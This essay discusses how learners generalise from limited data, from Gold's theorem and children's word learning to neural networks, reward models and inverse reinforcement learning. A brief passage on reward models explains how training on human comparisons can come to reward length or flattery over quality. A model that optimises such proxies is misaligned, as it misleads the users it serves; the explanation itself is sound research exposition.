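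If the learner gets stuck at some stage, it has failed to identify a finite language. If it never gets stuck, the text eventually includes every sentence of the infinite language, but the learner keeps changing its guess forever and so fails to identify that language. A learner that always guesses that the language contains only the sentences heard so far will identify every finite language but never the infinite one. If a learner guesses the infinite language when the true language is finite, it will never hear a sentence that contradicts its guess.

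Correction removes the difficulty. Suppose the learner receives every string, labeled "yes" or "no" according to whether it belongs to the language. The learner can guess the infinite language until it receives its first "no", and from then on guess the set of strings labeled "yes" so far. If the language is the infinite one, the learner never receives a "no", so its guess stays right. If the language is finite, the learner eventually receives a "no", and from then on its guess is right once every sentence in the language has appeared.

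Many people have misread the theorem. The difficulty comes from how the languages in the class are related. Johnson points out that it does not depend on how complicated their grammars are, since the languages in the proof are very simple. The theorem also applies to learners with biases. A learner that prefers small or simple languages will still fail on some language in the class. The remedy is to restrict the class, though it can still be infinite. According to *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021), Dana Angluin gave a complete characterization of the learnable classes. Roughly, each language must have a finite set of telltale sentences that no smaller language in the class fully contains.

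Nativists have argued that children must therefore have innate constraints on which languages they consider. But the theorem does not address where constraints come from, and nobody has shown that a child using general learning methods would have to be able to learn every finite language.

Gold's standard of success also differs greatly from what children achieve. Johnson notes that it sets no time limit, whereas children learn their language within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences on one estimate. In other respects it is far too strict, because the learner must end up with exactly the right language and must succeed on every text, including texts designed to mislead it. Such a text might hold back each new type of sentence until the learner has settled on a grammar, which no parent does. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every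 truth of arithmetic, a limit that causes no trouble for people who use calculators.

### Learning from what nobody says

If the sentences are random draws from the language, a learner that weighs probabilities can treat absent sentences as evidence, as the size principle allows. Suppose that in the infinite language, half of what people say is "a", a quarter is "aa", an eighth is "aaa", and so on. The probability that none of 50 sentences is longer than "aaa" is then (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 800. If the language is {a, aa, aaa}, that probability is 1. So hearing 50 sentences, none longer than "aaa", is strong evidence for the smaller language, even though every sentence fits both.

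The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children could avoid Gold's result by treating failed predictions as evidence. Johnson replies that the theorem also covers learners who do this, which is true if they must succeed on every text. A learner that weighs probabilities can avoid Gold's result only because the requirements change. It may fail on misleading texts if they are very unlikely to occur, but it has to assume something about how the sentences are chosen. Under these conditions, James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner could identify a broad class of grammars from sentences alone, if each grammar also specified how often its rules were used. Leslie Valiant's definition of learning, from the 1980s, relaxes the standard further by asking only that the learner probably be approximately correct. Shafer's *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021) presents the limitations of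 Gold's definition as motivation for some of Valiant's choices.

There is some evidence that children can recover from errors in grammar without correction. The linguist Brian MacWhinney lists competition between forms among the alternatives to innate constraints. For instance, each time a child hears "mice", that form becomes stronger and the child becomes less likely to say "mouses". Ramscar and Yarlett (2007) had children repeatedly name pictures of plural things without telling them whether they were right. The children had been saying "mouses", but their irregular plurals improved anyway.

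Ramscar et al. (2013) explain such changes by prediction error, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. A child who sees several mice and expects to hear "mouses" is wrong each time an adult says "mice". Their model predicted that practice with regular plurals such as "rats" would increase errors like "mouses" early in learning but reduce them later. In their experiment, this practice led to more errors in four-year-olds and fewer in six-year-olds. Correction probably can't explain that result, since neither group received any.

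Plurals are a favourable case, because adults often talk about mice and say "mice" when they do. The absence of a construction is much weaker evidence that it is ungrammatical if it would be rare anyway. If adults use a construction once in ten million sentences, a child who hears 4.3 million has about a 65 per cent chance of never hearing it. She can't tell from its absence whether it is wrong or merely unusual, so if she comes to reject it, she must be relying on something else, such as a correction or a bias.

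## What neural networks learn without built-in concepts

Researchers can't raise a child without corrections to see whether she learns anyway, but they can control exactly what a neural network experiences. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights, to improve the network's outputs. Because researchers choose the network's design and its data, they can test whether particular biases and a given amount of experience are enough to learn something.

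### What success and failure show

If a network learns a task, its biases and data were sufficient for that task. Such a result, called a sufficiency proof, counts against the claim that the task is impossible without some innate concept, as long as nobody built that concept into the network and the data were no richer than a child's. Part of Markman's case for constraints was a claim of this kind, that learning words without them would be hopeless.

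A neural network's success does not show that children learn in the same way. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, discuss an example from Philip Resnik, one of several critics who doubt that language models can explain how people process language. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes, so studying sharks would be a poor way to find out how dolphins hunt. Futrell and Mahowald answer that studying sharks would still make dolphin scientists question their assumptions about what hunting requires.

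Failure is harder to interpret. The network may have had too little data or the wrong kind, its design may have been unsuitable, or the test may have measured something else. A failure is therefore evidence only against that network trained on that data.

A successful network still has biases. Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models are evidence only against the view that the biases needed for language must be strict and specific to language. Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz object that every network has strict limits, because its design fixes what it can represent. Futrell and Mahowald reply that these limits matter less than the network's milder preferences among the things it can represent. A network with such preferences resembles the learner who allowed all 256 categories of toys but gave "red things" extra weight.

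Other critics object that a language model is too unlike a person if it can learn a language that breaks the rules of all human languages as easily as it learns English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that in a study they co-wrote, every such language was harder for the models to learn than English. Even if the objection were correct, it would not undermine a sufficiency proof, because a network that learned "grue" as easily as "green" would be a poor model of a child but would still show that "green" can be learned.

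### Words from one child's recordings

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network could learn words from what one boy saw and heard. He wore a head camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of video, about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period, which gave 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

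One part of the network turns a frame into a list of numbers, **v**. Another part turns an utterance into a list of the same length, **u**, by averaging the numbers for its words. Training takes a batch of frames and utterances and tries to increase, for each frame *i*, the share that goes to the utterance that accompanied it:

share = exp(**v**ᵢ·**u**ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(**v**ᵢ·**u**ⱼ / τ)

Here **v**·**u** measures how similar the two lists are, the sum covers every utterance in the batch, and τ controls how much small differences matter. Suppose there are two utterances, a frame has a similarity of 0.5 to its own utterance and 0.4 to the other, and τ is 0.07. The frame's own utterance then gets a share of about 0.81, and training adjusts the weights to raise that share. Training also does the same calculation for each utterance, summing over the frames in the batch.

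This is cross-situational learning, as in the example of the bat and the ball, but without a list of objects to start from. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the numbers for the word become more similar to those for frames that show balls. The method can also make the mistakes one would expect from association. The boy's family mostly said "hand" when he was playing with sand, and the network linked "hand" with sand.

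To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four images, and it chose the image whose numbers were most similar to the word's. One test used frames from the boy's recordings and 22 common concepts, such as "ball", "car" and "kitchen". The other used photographs of single objects on a white background and covered 64 concepts. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Network | Boy's own recordings | White background |
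|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |
| Trained with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Trained with random visual features | 38.0 | 23.4 |
| Full network | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Classifier trained on labelled frames | 81.6 | 90.7 |

The shuffled version had the same frames and words but performed at chance, so the full network must have learned from which words and frames occurred together. The full network had also learned its visual features from the boy's video, and it did much better than the version with random features. This result is relevant to an earlier difficulty for associationists, that the Rescorla-Wagner rule needs somebody to supply the cues.

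The white-background result is a better guide to whether the network had learned what the words referred to. In the boy's recordings, a crib appears in much the same room each time, so a network could recognise "crib" partly by the room. On a white background, the network scored above chance on 58 of the 64 concepts, but above 50 per cent on only 16. The unfamiliar backgrounds and the rarity of some words in the training data could both have lowered the scores. "Ball" had 481 training examples, while "kayak" and "tricycle" had three each.

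Neither test addresses Quine's puzzle. The network has to choose between pictures, so two meanings that fit the same pictures would get the same score. It could pass with a meaning such as "undetached ball parts" or "scene with a ball in it". Vong and colleagues also looked at which regions of an image most affected the match with a word. For "ball" and "car", these regions tended to contain the object, but for "cat" and "paper" they sometimes did not. The network had therefore learned something like a preference for whole objects, but not a consistent one.

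Vong and colleagues conclude that simple associative learning is enough to learn many links between words and things, and that a learner can make a real start without mutual exclusivity, a shape bias or similar constraints. The results support this modest conclusion but don't show that the same process could produce everything a two-year-old knows about words, such as that a name learned from a single example can apply to a toy she has never seen.

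The researchers mention several ways in which the network's task differed from a child's. It received written words, so it did not have to separate the words in a stream of speech, and it could process the same frames many times. But it received only still images, which make verbs hard to learn, and it could not pick anything up or ask for a name.

The most important difference for the dispute over innateness is that the boy chose what the camera recorded. He turned towards things that interested him, and his parents talked about what he was doing. If innate biases direct a child's attention to objects and people, those biases had already shaped the network's data. The study therefore shows that a fairly general learner can succeed with experience a child has selected, but not that a child without those biases would have had such useful experience.

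### Two more children

The boy might also have been unusual. He was later diagnosed with autism, though research has found only limited differences in how caregivers talk to autistic and other toddlers. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning Through a Child’s Egocentric*, therefore trained separate networks on recordings from him and two other children. Speech-recognition software transcribed 266,000 utterances from about 500 hours of video.

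In tests of 41 concepts, with four images to choose from each time, the best networks scored 51 per cent for the first boy, 49 per cent for the second and 43 per cent for the girl on frames from the same child's recordings. They scored lower on frames from another child's recordings, but still above chance. On images with white backgrounds, the first boy's networks scored 36 to 37 per cent and the other two children's networks about 30 per cent. Networks did as well on the original 22 concepts when they had trained only on different videos of the same boy, so they had not simply memorised the frames.

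These results make it unlikely that the first study's findings depended on one child's circumstances. But all three children came from English-speaking families in which the main caregiver was a psychologist, so they are a narrow sample.

Vong and Lake suggest that the results differ between children because of how often people talked about what was in view. The girl's parents often discussed other things. By an automatic measure, her recordings contained 3,223 well-matched pairs of frames and utterances, compared with 3,514 for the second boy and 9,320 for the first. The children rank in the same order by number of pairs as by score, but with three children this would happen by chance one time in six. The sizes of the differences also fit poorly, since the first boy had far more well-matched pairs than the second but his network scored only two points higher. The explanation is plausible,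 but testing it would require data from more children.

### Learning to see

The visual part of these networks learned from video alone, before any training on words. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020) had already used the same three children's recordings in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, where they asked how much of a child's early knowledge a general learning method could explain. One of their methods trained a network to identify which short stretch of the recordings a frame came from. Frames from the same few minutes tend to show the same things from different angles, so a network that does this well has to learn features that stay the same when the view changes. These features were useful for recognising everyday categories.

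*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) extended this to newer kinds of network. Orhan and Lake also had networks complete partly covered pictures. The networks could continue an object's rough outline and colour but had trouble with finer details.

The last row of the earlier table indicates how much such networks learn without words. Vong and colleagues kept the visual features that their network had learned from video fixed, and used labelled frames to train only a simple classifier on top of them. The classifier was 81.6 per cent accurate, and 65.9 per cent accurate with a hundredth of the labels. The features must therefore have separated most of the 22 categories before anyone named them. This makes it easier to see how a child could learn a word from a few examples, because she only has to attach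 it to a grouping she has already formed.

The designers still supplied some biases. Many image networks are convolutional: they apply the same small pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, and so treat a thing alike wherever it appears. When Vong and Lake used a design with less of that assumption built in, accuracy fell only from 61.6 to 56.9 per cent, although they also switched to automatic transcripts at the same time. But they also trained the network to treat a cropped or mirrored frame as showing the same thing as the original. And since the frames came without dates, the network could not represent "grue". These biases are much more general than a concept of an object, as empiricists would hope.

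The completed pictures resemble the partly hidden rods and triangles in the experiments on core knowledge. They show that a learner could learn to complete objects from experience, but not that infants do. Newly hatched chicks do something similar after seeing very little, so at least one kind of brain can do it with much less visual experience than two years of video.

### Children and networks with few labels

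Networks can learn the same categories as children and still generalise differently. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a small convolutional network. A category such as "modi" depended on size, shape or surface pattern. The learner saw six pairs of objects, and one, three or all six were labelled with statements such as "These are both modis" or "Only this is a modi". The experimenter told the children only to look at the other pairs. The test used 12 new objects, half of them modis.

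In some categories, the paired objects were closely matched, so the relevant feature was easy to pick out. The table gives the average percentage correct for these categories.

| Feature | Children, one label | Children, six labels | Network, one label | Network, six labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69 | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| Shape | 100 | 96 | 53 | 80 |
| Pattern | 100 | 100 | 68 | 90 |

The children learned categories based on shape from a single labelled pair, while the network needed more labels and still did worse. With only one label, the network did better than the children on size. The contrast was sharper when the pairs were poorly matched. The network scored 100 per cent on size and no more than 60 per cent on shape, while the children scored about 50 per cent on size and between 79 and 94 per cent on shape. Extra labels did not reliably help the children when results were averaged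 over all the categories.

These numbers don't show which learner was better overall, because the children and the network were scored and trained differently. The children's score counted only how many of the six modis they identified, so a child who called everything a modi would have scored 100 per cent. The network's score also counted mistakes on the other objects. But the network had an advantage in training, which indicated whether the objects in an unlabelled pair belonged to the same category. The difference in which features were easy is more informative, since neither the scoring nor the training obviously favours shape for children and size for the network. But children of this age have had years to learn that shape matters, so the study doesn't show that their preference is innate.

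People once thought that image networks were generally weak with shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, relied mainly on texture. Given a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, they usually answered "elephant", while people nearly always answered "cat". When the researchers retrained a network on pictures with scrambled textures, it favoured shape. So the texture bias came largely from the training data, much as Smith and her colleagues think children's shape bias comes from the names they hear.

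Later networks came closer to people. In 2023 Google researchers described one, trained on about four billion images, that went by shape in 87 per cent of cases where shape and texture conflicted, compared with about 96 per cent for people and 20 to 30 per cent for most earlier networks. The network figures don't cover today's leading models, which are newer and learn from text as well as images. But it is no longer safe to say that neural networks in general rely on texture where people rely on shape.

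### A test of overhypotheses that no learner could pass

Cacioli's small language models scored at chance on new nouns, but this is no evidence that they cannot learn an overhypothesis such as the shape bias. The test gave no example of what the new nouns named, so any learner would have had to guess.

Cacioli also ran a fairer test, in which the model first read one sentence about the new noun, such as "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", where "sallo" is a shape. The right shape's average position in the model's ranking improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. A learner with the overhypothesis should have expected the shape to recur only for "zull".

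That is little evidence against the models, because they could barely tell one new noun from another. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers that training adjusts. The numbers for the new nouns had not been trained, so the models processed all of these nouns in nearly the same way. When Cacioli gave the new nouns the numbers of familiar nouns, this similarity disappeared. A better test would use new nouns that the models can tell apart and give an example of each before asking about it.

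A more informative result from the study came from some models that learned from sentences in which one group of nouns went with shapes and another with textures. For the texture group, they chose correctly at least 98 per cent of the time when the sentence had its usual form, but only 14 to 24 per cent of the time when given the noun alone. They had apparently learned what usually comes next in a certain kind of sentence instead of what the noun implies. Cacioli acknowledges that the repetitive sentences may have encouraged this shortcut.

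### How training gives a network new biases

A network can acquire an overhypothesis if its training rewards it for learning new categories quickly. This is the idea of meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks. Each task has a few examples to learn from and some further items to test what it learned. In one version, the network starts every task with the same weights, θ, and adjusts them to fit the examples:

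θₖ = θ − η∇L(θ; examples of task *k*)

L is the error, ∇L is the direction in which it grows fastest, and η is the size of the adjustment. Ordinary training would stop there. Meta-learning also changes the starting weights, to reduce the total error on the test items *after* the adjustment:

choose θ to minimise Σₖ L(θₖ; test items of task *k*)

The starting weights come to hold whatever the tasks have in common, and so work like a prior.

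A similar change to the Rescorla-Wagner rule shows the effect. Suppose a learner sees one dax, which is round and red, and αβ is 0.5 for both shape and colour. "Round" and "red" each gain a strength of 0.5, so a round blue toy and a square red toy are equally good candidates for the next dax. Now suppose that practice on many categories defined by shape has raised αβ to 0.9 for shape and lowered it to 0.1 for colour. The learner now has a shape bias, so after the same single example the round blue toy is the better candidate, by 0.9 to 0.1.

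Griffiths and colleagues use the same kind of case to explain meta-learning, and point out that if the practice categories depended on colour, the network would acquire a colour bias. The tasks therefore determine the bias, and in most experiments the researchers choose the tasks. Thomas McCoy and Griffiths gave a network a prior over simple artificial languages by having it practise on languages generated from a Bayesian model with that prior. Their experiment shows that a network can hold such a bias without explicit rules, but not where a child would get one.

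Meta-learning is compatible with both sides of the dispute over innateness. The practice tasks may correspond to the words a child has learned so far, in which case the resulting bias is learned, or to problems her ancestors faced, in which case the bias evolved and she is born with it.

In a second version of meta-learning, the weights stay fixed during a new task, and the network receives the examples as part of its input. Large language models can learn this way after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Text is full of patterns, such as lists, tables and translations, that a model must pick up from the first few cases to predict the rest well. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a pretrained network can have entirely different biases from an untrained network of the same design.

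Pretraining can even produce preferences that the text contains no direct evidence for. For *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) rewrote a sample of Wikipedia so that no noun had more than one modifier from the types they studied. A phrase like "two fluffy dogs" became separate phrases about two dogs and fluffy dogs. Models trained on this text still preferred the usual order to reversals such as "fluffy two dogs" in 70 to 76 per cent of test pairs, where chance was 50 per cent. The researchers could not trace the preference to how often the words occurred or how closely they went together, so its source is still unclear.

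### The data gap and ARC-AGI-2

Large language models learn these biases from trillions of words, at least 10,000 times the estimates of 10 to 100 million that Griffiths and colleagues cite for a human learner. Models trained on about as many words as a child hears have less impressive linguistic abilities. Griffiths and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the models lack human biases. The inference is reasonable, though the word counts leave out what children learn by seeing, touching and talking to people.

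Brenden Lake, who worked on most of the head-camera studies, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise in meaningful ways. The results with the first boy support this for familiar scenes. There, the network trained on his recordings came within about five percentage points of CLIP, using roughly a ten-thousandth as many pairs of images and text. On white backgrounds, however, CLIP scored 99.4 per cent and the boy's network 34.7 per cent. More of the same data would probably not close that gap, because when Vong and Lake used about three and a half times as much of the boy's data, accuracy on his own recordings rose only from about 57 to 63 per cent.

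With enough data, networks can now do tasks that seemed to require core knowledge. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to move every shape until it touches a wall, or to keep only the largest one. François Chollet, who created the original version of the test, designed it to need little beyond core knowledge, such as ideas of objects, number and simple geometry, so that it would measure how well a solver learns from few examples. Scores verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, rose from 3 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

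The later scores show that systems trained largely on text and practice problems can acquire whatever such puzzles require, without anyone building core knowledge into them. The low scores of 2025 therefore reflected the limits of the models of that time, not of neural networks in general. The puzzles are less demanding in one respect than what an infant faces, because a grid of coloured squares is much tidier than an everyday scene such as a kitchen.

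The success of models on ARC-AGI-2 does not prove that children could learn concepts without having any built in, because the models had far more data than a child receives, much of it written by people who already had concepts of objects and number. To prove this, a network would have to solve such puzzles after training on something closer to what a child sees and hears. Griffiths and colleagues wrote in 2025 that networks trained on that kind of input could not yet reason well with abstract rules.

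## Why preferences and rewards leave values open

A pretrained language model can predict how a text continues, but the most likely continuation is not always a good answer. Developers therefore usually train the model further on people's judgements of its outputs. These judgements are often evaluative feedback, such as choosing the better of two answers. Such choices fit many sets of values, just as examples of "dog" fit many concepts, so a machine that learns from them also needs a bias.

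### Scores from comparisons

A reward model takes a question and an answer and produces a score. To train one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer they prefer. If the model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is assumed to be the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

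If the two answers have equal scores, the probability that A is chosen is 0.5. It is 0.73 if A leads by one point and 0.95 if A leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then use the scores to train a language model, which becomes more likely to produce answers that score highly.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score changes none of the probabilities. This ambiguity is harmless because the answers keep the same ranking, but other ambiguities are not. Suppose that in every training pair the better answer is one unit better and also one unit longer. A rule that scores quality and a rule that scores length both put the better answer one point ahead, which gives it a 0.73 probability of being preferred. Any weighted average of the two rules does the same. A million more pairs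 like these would not distinguish the rules, but a pair in which the better answer is one unit shorter would.

| Rule | Better answer is one unit longer | Better answer is one unit shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Score quality | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Score length | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Average quality and length | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Suppose that people judge by quality, and that a learner starts out undecided between quality and length. It would need six or seven judgements, on average, of pairs that separate the two to be 95 per cent sure of quality. Developers can therefore remove this ambiguity with little data once somebody has thought of it. But answers also differ in tone, confidence, layout and how far they agree with the reader, and developers can't collect pairs that separate quality from every such feature and combination of features. The people judging may also like long answers for their own sake,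 in which case the extra pairs would train the reward model on that preference rather than on quality.

Training a language model on the scores makes the ambiguity more serious. Under the length rule, an answer with a quality of 1 and a length of 10 beats an answer with a quality and length of 5. The original pairs may not have included any answer that long and that bad, but training for length will produce some. A rule that worked well on the pairs can therefore fail badly on the outputs it rewards.

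Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite comparisons or expert demonstrations. How much this matters depends on what the reward function is for. For example, adding a constant to every score makes no difference to a system that only has to pick the best answer.

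### Rewards from behaviour

A machine could work out what people want by watching what they do, instead of asking them to compare answers. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a value, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

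Even if the person plans perfectly, her behaviour reveals only how much better one action is than another in the long run. With ten situations and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to infer, but her behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers. The observer needs ten more assumptions, such as a set value for the reward of one action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that economists and computer scientists make different assumptions because they want the inferred rewards for different purposes.

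The gap can be worse for people than for idealised planners. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of someone who discounts this way generally reveals too little about her rewards to identify the best course of action for her.

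### Goals and planning

Someone who misses a goal may have planned badly, or she may never have wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle which. They divide a person into two parts:

- The reward function, R, represents everything she wants.
- The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skill, mistakes and biases.

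A person's planner, p, and reward function, R, together produce her policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation. The observer knows the whole policy, so watching her further would add nothing. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair fit. The proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

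Suppose Ana says she wants to exercise but watches television most evenings. The table lists five explanations of her behaviour and what a machine acting on each one would do to help her.

| What Ana wants | How she plans | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| To be fit, and to relax sometimes | Fairly well, but she gives in to temptation | Make it easier to exercise |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine | Nothing would help or harm her |
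| To do whatever she is doing at the time | She always picks the best action | Leave her alone |
| To avoid whatever she is doing at the time | She always picks the worst action | Stop her doing what she chooses |
| To be unfit, and never to relax | As in the first row, but she pursues the opposite of what she wants | Make it harder to exercise |

Most people would accept the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate, because each puts all the detail of Ana's behaviour into either the planner or the reward function and leaves the other almost empty. The last one reverses both the planner and the reward function of the first, and the two reversals cancel out.

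All five predict the same behaviour. Asking Ana what she wants does not help, because her answer is also behaviour that each planner can account for. In the example of long and short answers, a new type of pair could separate quality from length, but here no further observation can separate the explanations. The same is true of "gavagai" and undetached rabbit parts, though the choice between explanations matters much more in practice in Ana's case. A machine's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best it could have done. Whatever the machine does for Ana, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

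### Why simplicity is not enough

A preference for simple hypotheses is the usual way round a no-free-lunch theorem, and it seems promising here, since an Ana who hates everything she does sounds like a contrived hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity fails. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and reason as follows:

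1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Running its planner on its reward function gives Ana's policy, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer than a program for the pair.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the reward function can be 1 for whatever action the policy specifies and 0 for every other action.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair of all.

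If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 100, every degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits. Reversing a planner and its reward function also takes very few instructions, so simplicity barely distinguishes what Ana wants from its exact opposite. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, because the planner that ignores its reward function is as fast as the policy itself.

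But an explanation that is "nearly as simple" can still be much less probable. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of length. If the sensible explanation of Ana were 20 bits shorter than a degenerate one, the prior would favour it by about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also requires the sensible explanation to be considerably longer than the degenerate ones, which they conjecture but do not prove.

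They give three main reasons. First, a sensible explanation has to specify every bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and the same person can change her mind after hearing an argument. Third, after centuries of trying, nobody has found a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour.

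Critics reply that these reasons show only that a sensible explanation is complicated. Ana's behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to describe it might be to state her real goals and her real way of planning, then apply the planning to the goals. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus a few more instructions, so simplicity would favour the sensible one. The critics add that anyone could explain the history of the universe with empty laws and initial conditions that list every event, yet few physicists conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

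A defender can answer that physicists need laws for predictions, and that simplicity can also help to predict Ana. But dividing her behaviour into goals and mistakes also requires information about which of her actions were mistakes. If no short program can derive that from her behaviour, a sensible explanation must be longer than a description of the behaviour alone. This answer is plausible, especially as nobody has shown that a brain contains one part that holds goals and another that pursues them, but it does not prove the conjecture. Behaviour without assumptions certainly leaves the goals open, but it is only a well-supported suspicion that simplicity cannot be the missing assumption.

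### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" that observation alone cannot supply. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One might be that people get what they want more often than chance would predict, which would rule out the Ana who always picks the worst action. Another might be that regret is usually a sign of a mistake, which would count against the Ana who wants whatever she is doing.

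This applies Mitchell's argument for inductive bias to values, so it does not show that the starting assumptions must be detailed or specific to human goals. For example, a child who assumed only that people usually mean what they say could learn much more from what they told her.

Looking inside someone's head would not remove the need for such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice has very strong cards but Bob bets with great confidence, and she calls. She may want money and be relying on the odds, which favour her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. In this hand, the two goals are opposites. If we could read the steps of her reasoning, we might see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first need to know what each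 part of the reasoning stood for, which is a translation problem much like the one Quine's linguist faced.

Reward models already rely on a normative assumption. The logistic formula implies that people choose the better answer more often than the worse one, and that their mistakes are random and rarer when the difference is large. This rules out the possibility that people consistently pick what they dislike. It also means that every consistent preference counts as a value, so if people reliably choose flattering answers against their own better judgement, flattery gets a high score.

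Some researchers have tried weaker assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts that behaviour which maximises a reward function also minimises its negative, and looks for assumptions more realistic than near-perfect planning that would let a machine learn a person's biases from how she acts in several tasks.

Assumptions about how a person behaves do not have to be exactly right to be useful. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, in theory, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person's behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward. But in its experiments, which covered several biases and environments, the inferred rewards consistently improved as the model did. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to ordinary cases, although a system that acts on the inferred reward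 could turn an ordinary case into an unusual one.

### Knowing a person's concepts

To work out what someone wants, an observer also has to know how she sees her situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane because she has not noticed it. An observer who assumes she has noticed it might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

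In the standard method, the observer assumes that the person plans with an accurate model of what each action leads to, and infers only her rewards. Rane and colleagues have the observer infer two things together, her rewards, R, and her own simplified model of the situation, T̃, which they call a construal. If ζ is the path she takes, then

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Suppose Alice can get coffee from a bakery or a fast food restaurant, and always goes to the one she prefers if she thinks she can reach it. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can enter only through an unlocked building. She goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows this route concludes that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who thinks she is equally likely to know or not know the route, and starts with no view about her preference, concludes that there is a one in three chance she prefers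 the bakery. If Alice later chooses a bakery on an open street over the same restaurant, the only remaining explanation is that she prefers the bakery and did not know the route. The observer who assumed she knew it would have to treat one of her two choices as an error.

Rane and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse a machine could do by ignoring construals:

γ · R_max · D / (1 − γ)²

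R_max is the largest reward, D is the greatest difference between the true effects of an action and the effects the person expects, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The other two terms are multiplied by 90 if γ is 0.9 and by 9,900 if γ is 0.99. So a small misunderstanding could lead to a large loss when the distant future matters, though the formula gives only the worst case.

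To test whether people reason this way, Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants the paths of simulated people through three mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks, some with pale notches that a person could walk through. Participants judged whether each simulated person knew about the notches and which goal they preferred.

| Simulated person | Participants who identified the preferred goal |
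|---|---|
| Knows about notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Knows about notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Does not know, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Does not know, prefers pink | 70% |

The last case was hard because the person went to the yellow goal in two of the three mazes, where they could reach the pink one only through a notch. The model that inferred only rewards assigned a high probability to this person preferring yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink, as most participants did.

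The instructions told participants that people might not be paying attention to the notches, and would always pick their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. So the experiment shows that participants can use this information, not that they would have thought of it themselves. The researchers also supplied the one feature about which observers and travellers could differ. They acknowledge that real situations have countless such features, and each additional one gives the observer more explanations to choose between.

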